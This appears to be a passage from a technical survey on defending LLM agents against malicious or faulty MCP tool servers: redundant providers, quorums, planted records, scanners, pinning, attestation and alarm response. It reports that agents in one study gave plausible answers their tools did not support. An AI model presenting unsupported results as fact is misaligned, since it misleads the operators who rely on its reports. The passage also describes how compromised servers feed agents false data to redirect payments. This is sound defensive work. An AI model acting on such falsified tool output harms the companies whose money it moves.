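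The simulator injected four kinds of fault. A request could take effect but time out, a change could stay invisible for a while, only part of an action could go through, or another user's change could interfere. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. One version of the agent retried immediately after an error. The other ran inside a wrapper, which is code around the tool call, that first read the state of the system and retried only if the action had not happened. Each version ran 25 times per task and fault level, for 300 runs in all.

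| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, check first | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

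On the invoice task at the high fault setting, plain retry succeeded in 96% of runs but produced duplicates in 76%, a problem that success rates alone would have hidden. The wrapper reduced duplicates in every row, but with 25 runs per cell, the reductions on the customer task at low and medium faults fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper's summary calls the reduction significant in all settings, which its table does not support.

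Checking first did not prevent all duplicates, probably in part because the delayed changes can make a finished action look as if it never happened. The wrapper therefore lets a check return "unknown" as well as yes or no. If the result is "unknown", the wrapper waits and checks again. This does not help when a check gives a definite answer based on outdated data.

Some of the improvement may also come from idempotency keys, because Mansoor and colleagues told the plain-retry agent to leave them out, while the wrapper used them. A separate trial on the customer task at medium faults provides a little more evidence. Plain retry produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, checking and then retrying in about 28%, and checking without ever retrying in about 20%. The version that never retried also had the highest success rate, about 80%. For a payment, that supports stopping and asking a person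 when the read-back is unclear.

All the faults in this study were accidental. The check read the simulator's real state, which might be out of date but was never false. An attacker who controls the payment server could report that a completed payment had failed, so that the agent pays again. The attacker could also repeat the false report when the wrapper checks. Reading through a second provider should prevent this, but the study did not test it. The study covers one small model and two tasks, with handwritten checks for each task, so its percentages are unlikely to apply to a real bank or mail service.

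### Tools with no second provider

Some tools have no alternative. About a quarter of the capabilities in MCPacific contain only one tool, and a company's private database may have a single server that nobody else could run. In these cases, the operator has to find something else to compare the tool's answers with.

The most direct check is to read the source without the server. If an agent asks a database server for a customer's balance, the comparator can run its own query through a separate read-only account. Comparing the two results exposes a server that changes or drops records. It cannot expose false data in the database itself. Someone also has to write and maintain a query for each kind of question, and a company that did this for every question would have little need for the tool server. Direct reads therefore make most sense for a random sample of calls and for the few that matter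 most. The separate query should not run on the tool server's machine or use its password, or an attacker could interfere with both.

If a direct read isn't possible, the operator can plant test records with known answers. For example, the company adds a fictitious customer with a balance of €4,317.20 and has the agent ask about that customer from time to time. A different balance, or a reply that no such customer exists, shows something is wrong. Test records are especially good for finding omissions because the operator knows the records exist.

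The test records have to be hard to tell from real ones. An attacker who can read the database may notice a customer who never buys anything, so the operator should vary the records, give them some activity and replace them occasionally. Even then, a server that falsifies only one real customer's balance will answer every test correctly. The test records also have to stay out of invoices, mailings and the company's accounts, so the operator needs a list of them that the tool server can't reach.

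A planted record can also reveal theft, which comparing answers cannot detect. If the fictitious customer has an email address that the company uses nowhere else, a message to that address means the record has leaked. The message won't show which program leaked the record, and this method won't detect a thief who never writes to the address.

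## What redundancy costs and when to use it

Almost every check described so far needs at least one extra call. The fee for that call is often the smallest drawback. The operator also has to wait longer, maintain more adapters, investigate false alarms and share requests with more companies.

### Fees and tokens

The cost of an extra call depends on whether the comparator or the model makes it. If the comparator sends the request to a second provider, the model still has one tool and gets one result, so the operator pays only the second provider's fee. If the model calls each provider in turn, every extra call needs another request to the model that repeats the system prompt, tool descriptions and task history.

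*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) measured how expensive these repeats are, using logs of 820 completed tasks in which nine models used MCP tools for the time, maps and web browsing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 27,268 input tokens and 271 output tokens per request. Each request cost 5.4 cents, compared with 0.14 cents for GPT-4o-mini. A Claude task took about six requests and 71 seconds, so one more request would add roughly 12 seconds. The experiments ended in May 2025 and both models are now old, so an operator should measure current costs before setting a budget.

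Prompts also grew roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools. Describing three price tools therefore adds to the cost of every request, including those that have nothing to do with prices. The comparator can avoid this by offering the model a single price tool, with a description that the operator wrote. This also keeps the providers' descriptions from reaching the model, including altered ones, which comparing answers cannot detect.

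### Waiting for enough answers

The comparator can query all the providers at once, but it has to wait for as many replies as the quorum requires. Suppose each server independently takes more than five seconds on 5% of calls:

| Replies needed | Calls that take more than five seconds |
|---|---|
| One server | 5% |
| Both of two servers | 9.8% |
| All of three servers | 14.3% |
| Any two of three servers | 0.7% |

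The last row assumes that the two fastest replies match. If they do, a third provider can make the system faster than a single server, but it adds another fee. Comparing tool results should take much less time than repeating the whole task, which roughly doubled the running time in ToxicBench.

### When honest servers fail

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much ordinary faults affect agents, using a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and introduces faults. When it introduced none, the program added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call, which suggests that a comparator's own processing need not take long either.

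To choose realistic faults, the team used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from MCP server projects. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed content with no error message, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Agents built on three frameworks then attempted 25 tasks with two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

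With faults, the average task-completion score, judged by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

The scores show how badly an agent can do once a tool has stopped working properly. They do not mean that agents normally lose 60% of their performance to faulty tools. The mix of faults reflects what people report, which may differ from what goes wrong on an average call, and in most runs a single permanent fault affected every tool call from the start.

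Each task used one server, so the study did not test redundancy. A comparator that needs answers from two providers will encounter these faults about twice as often as an agent that uses one. If each provider has a fault on 0.5% of calls, about 1% of comparisons will involve one. With the study's mix of faults, about 0.8% of comparisons would lack an answer, and about 0.2% would contain bad content and could raise a false alarm. In both cases, the agent receives a failed call instead of a result. A third provider can prevent many of these failures by supplying the second matching answer.

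Retrying may not help much, because about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed the cause. However, Iannillo and colleagues warn that problem reports over-represent such faults. In their case studies, agents kept calling broken tools with small changes to the arguments. The comparator should therefore tell the agent not to retry. It should also stop querying a server after several failures in a row, apart from an occasional test. Otherwise, a server that never replies could delay every comparison until the timeout (60 seconds in this study).

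### Upkeep and false alarms

Every provider needs an adapter, and someone has to repair it when the provider changes its tool. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the entire official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. If this rate applied independently to three providers, the chance that at least one had changed would be 88%.

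Many of these changes need no work, since a rewritten description does not break an adapter. But the registry does not record tool definitions, so the count leaves out changes to argument names, which can break an adapter. To catch those changes, the operator has to save each provider's definitions and watch for differences.

Server faults add to the work. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 discussions of confirmed faults into 27 kinds. The 55 MCP developers who answered its survey had experienced an average of 20 of these. In one kind, a server accepts a setting but never applies it. An honest provider with this fault might accept a request for prices in euros and return them in dollars, which would look like a false answer.

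Somebody has to investigate each mismatch that remains after a repeat query. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* warns of alert fatigue in a related tool, which asks users to approve server changes. If changes are frequent, users may miss signs of an attack or stop using the tool. Trail of Bits recommends that security engineers review frequent changes centrally, and the same arrangement would suit a comparator's alarms.

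### More providers see each request

Each extra provider learns what the agent asked. Suppose each one has an independent 2% chance of being malicious, and malicious providers return the same false answer:

| Providers and quorum | At least one malicious provider sees the request | Enough malicious providers to pass a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% |
| Two, both must match | 4.0% | 0.04% |
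| Three, any two must match | 5.9% | 0.12% |

If each of three providers has a 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The answers are much more trustworthy than with one provider, but the requests are almost three times as likely to reach an attacker. This added exposure could matter a great deal when a request concerns a patient's medicines or a company's takeover plans, though it hardly matters for an exchange rate.

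The operator can reduce this exposure by querying the third provider only when the other two disagree. For public data, the comparator can also request more data than necessary, such as all of a day's exchange rates, so that the provider does not learn which rate the agent needed. Private data is harder to protect because each provider usually needs its own credential for the user's account, which gives attackers another credential to steal.

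A server on the user's own machine can do harm before it answers a request. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested a server with harmful startup code in three agent applications, and the attack succeeded in every trial. Operators should therefore be wary of installing an unfamiliar local server just to check another one.

### Choosing which calls to compare

Comparing every call gives the most protection but requires the most extra calls. Comparing only the calls that supply data for a high-stakes action, such as a payment, requires fewer. An agent may look up a supplier's bank account at the start of a task and pay an hour later, so just before the payment, the comparator should check every value the payment depends on, however early the agent obtained it. This schedule misses false answers in all the other calls.

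The operator can also compare a random sample of calls. If the comparator checks a share *q* of calls, catches a share *d* of the false answers it checks, and the server returns *k* false answers, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *qd*)^*k*

With 10% of calls checked, 90% of checked false answers caught and 20 false answers returned, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. But if the server stays in use throughout, the checks will catch only about two of the 20 on average, and the agent may act on the other 18. If the operator drops the server at the first alarm, an average of 8.6 false answers will still reach the agent undetected.

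Checking half the calls would reduce that average to 1.2. The formula assumes that the comparator picks calls at random and that the server cannot detect which ones are checked. If a server returns only one false answer, checking 10% of calls gives a 9% chance of catching it.

Random checks therefore suit large numbers of small decisions that the operator can correct later.

### A monthly budget

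Consider a fictional purchasing agent that makes 30,000 read calls a month. Of these, 600 look up a supplier's account number before a payment of $2,000. The company uses the following prices and rates:

- A call to the second provider costs $0.01.
- Adapter upkeep takes three hours a month at $80 an hour.
- False alarms follow 0.2% of comparisons, and each takes 15 minutes ($20) to investigate.
- Each comparison adds one second of waiting.

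The last column of the table shows the average loss in a month when a compromised server returns 20 false account numbers. The calculation assumes that a comparison catches 90% of them, that the company stops using the server at the first alarm, and that it recovers none of the money already paid.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Fees | False alarms | Upkeep | Total cost | Average loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
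| No comparison | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Every call | 30,000 | $300 | $1,200 | $240 | $1,740 | About $220 |
| Calls before a payment | 600 | $6 | $24 | $240 | $270 | About $220 |
| Random 10% of calls | 3,000 | $30 | $120 | $240 | $390 | About $17,200 |

Comparing every call would also add more than eight hours of waiting over the month, versus ten minutes for the payment lookups and 50 minutes for the random sample. The totals leave out the small fees for repeat queries after a mismatch.

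Most of the cost of comparing every call comes from false alarms. Halving their rate would save $600 a month, twice what a free second provider would save. Having the model make the second call itself would add about $1,600, at the price Ding and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

For this agent, checking the payment lookups is the best of the three schedules. It protects the payments just as well as comparing every call does, and it costs $1,470 less. It would pay for itself if the chance of such an attack in any month were above about 0.7%, though nobody knows the real figure. Also checking a random 10% of the remaining calls would bring the total to about $417 and give the company some chance of noticing a server that falsifies other data.

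A second provider may not be worth the upkeep if an agent only drafts summaries that a person checks against the original documents. Comparing providers makes most sense when a false answer could cause a serious loss, the agent's action is hard to reverse, and an independent provider normally gives the same answer.

### Scanners

Scanners inspect a server's code or tool descriptions, usually before anyone uses it. They can find theft and other side effects that comparison misses, but their error rates are high. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had coding models write malicious functions and hid them in 5,727 real tools. They tested six scanners on these tools and on 1,147 repositories of tools they considered benign. The table gives overall rates, calculated from their results, for four of the scanners and for all six together.

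| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Over 99% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 14% | 63% |
| All six together | 8% | 66% |

The last row counts a tool as flagged if any scanner flagged it. This rule missed few malicious tools but also flagged two thirds of the benign repositories, so it would probably have flagged many of the altered tools even without the malicious code. The six scanners together missed about a quarter of 1,300 malicious functions that Hu and colleagues had not hidden in real tools.

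All the malicious functions had side effects, such as copying files, deleting records or overloading the processor. None simply returned a false answer. *When MCP Servers Attack* tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers, a set that included this kind of attack. The better scanner caught all ten servers with harmful startup code but only two of the ten that attacked through their tools' output. It took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per server. The other scanner caught four of the 120. Weibo Zhao, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* that he knew of no tool that covered all 12 kinds of attack in the study.

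Scanners for agent skills have similar problems. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), one scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of benign ones, while another caught 25.3% and flagged 49.9%. Comparing scanners does not solve this. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 skills they all covered, so an operator who investigated every disagreement would have too much to read.

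Accidental flaws seem easier to find than malice. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for places where untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. In the paper's own tests, the scanner missed ten of 130 vulnerable servers and flagged none of 130 servers with no known flaw of this type. Such a scan can help a provider fix flaws that an attacker might use to take over its server.

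### Pinning and attestation

Pinning restricts a server to what the operator has approved. A lock file pins a local server's code. For tool descriptions, Trail of Bits built a wrapper that enforces trust on first use. It blocks a new server until the user approves it, and does the same for any tool whose description or parameters later change.

The operator should pin the network address as well. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same registry name, and the protocol does not notify existing users of such a move. Some of these moves may have been routine changes of hosting, but an attacker who redirected a server would leave the same record.

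Hardware attestation can show that a remote operator has changed the code behind an unchanged address and description, which pinning cannot do. The server runs in a protected area of the processor, which hashes the loaded code and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of reviewed code. For this to work, the provider has to publish the code and build it so that it always gives the same hash, and the user has to trust the chip maker. Even then, the approved code may contain a flaw or pass on false data it receives.

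| Attack | Scanner | Pinning | Attestation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft alongside a correct answer | Sometimes, if the code is readable | Only if it arrives in an update | Only if it alters approved code | No |
| Tool description changed after approval | Sometimes | Yes | Only if it alters approved code | No |
| Code replaced on a remote server | No | No | Yes | Only if the answers change |
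| False answer from approved code | Rarely | No | No | Yes, if the other provider is right |
| False data at the upstream source | No | No | No | Yes, if the other source is right |

For a local server, pinning takes little effort and covers attacks that comparison misses, so an operator should normally use it before paying for a second provider. An operator has fewer options with a remote server. If the server provides neither readable code nor attestation, comparison may be the only way to test what it returns.

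### Responding to an alarm

If the purchasing agent is about to pay a supplier and two providers return different account numbers, the comparator should report a failed lookup, as it does for any mismatch. It should also hold the payment and save the request, both full replies and the times. Software that the agent cannot override must enforce the hold, because agents sometimes carry on without tool results. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, agents gave plausible answers that their tools did not support in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the 450 matching runs without faults.

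If the mismatch survives a repeat query, the comparator should ask another provider, preferably one that shares no code, host or data source with the others. It helps to keep this provider in reserve, because an attacker who does not know about it is unlikely to have compromised it. If its answer matches one of the others, the quorum rule would allow the payment. But when the dispute is over an account number, a person should still call the supplier on a phone number the company already had, since a call costs far less than a lost payment.

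The operator can then quarantine the server that lost the vote by sending it no more requests, withdrawing its credentials and removing its tool descriptions from the model's context. If the server ran locally, the operator should cut off its network access and keep a copy as evidence. If two servers conflict and no other provider is available, neither should supply data for payments until someone has found the cause.

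Quarantine should be reversible, because the outvoted server may be honest. Trail of Bits' wrapper, for example, can withhold a single reply that looks like an attack until a person has reviewed it, then release it if the alarm was false. An operator could readmit a whole server gradually, first comparing its answers with other servers' answers for a few weeks without using them.

The false answer that caused the alarm may not have been the first, so the operator also needs to review past calls. The comparator can send the logged requests to another provider and compare the new replies with the stored ones. At one cent per call, rechecking a month of payment lookups would cost the purchasing company $6, and rechecking all 30,000 calls would cost $300. Rechecking works well for a closing price on a known date, but a past request for the latest price can be checked only if another provider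 keeps a detailed price history.

The log should link each reply to the action that followed, so the company can quickly find payments it may still be able to stop. The review should begin with those payments and go back to the first day the company used the server, since a successful comparison does not show that earlier calls were safe.
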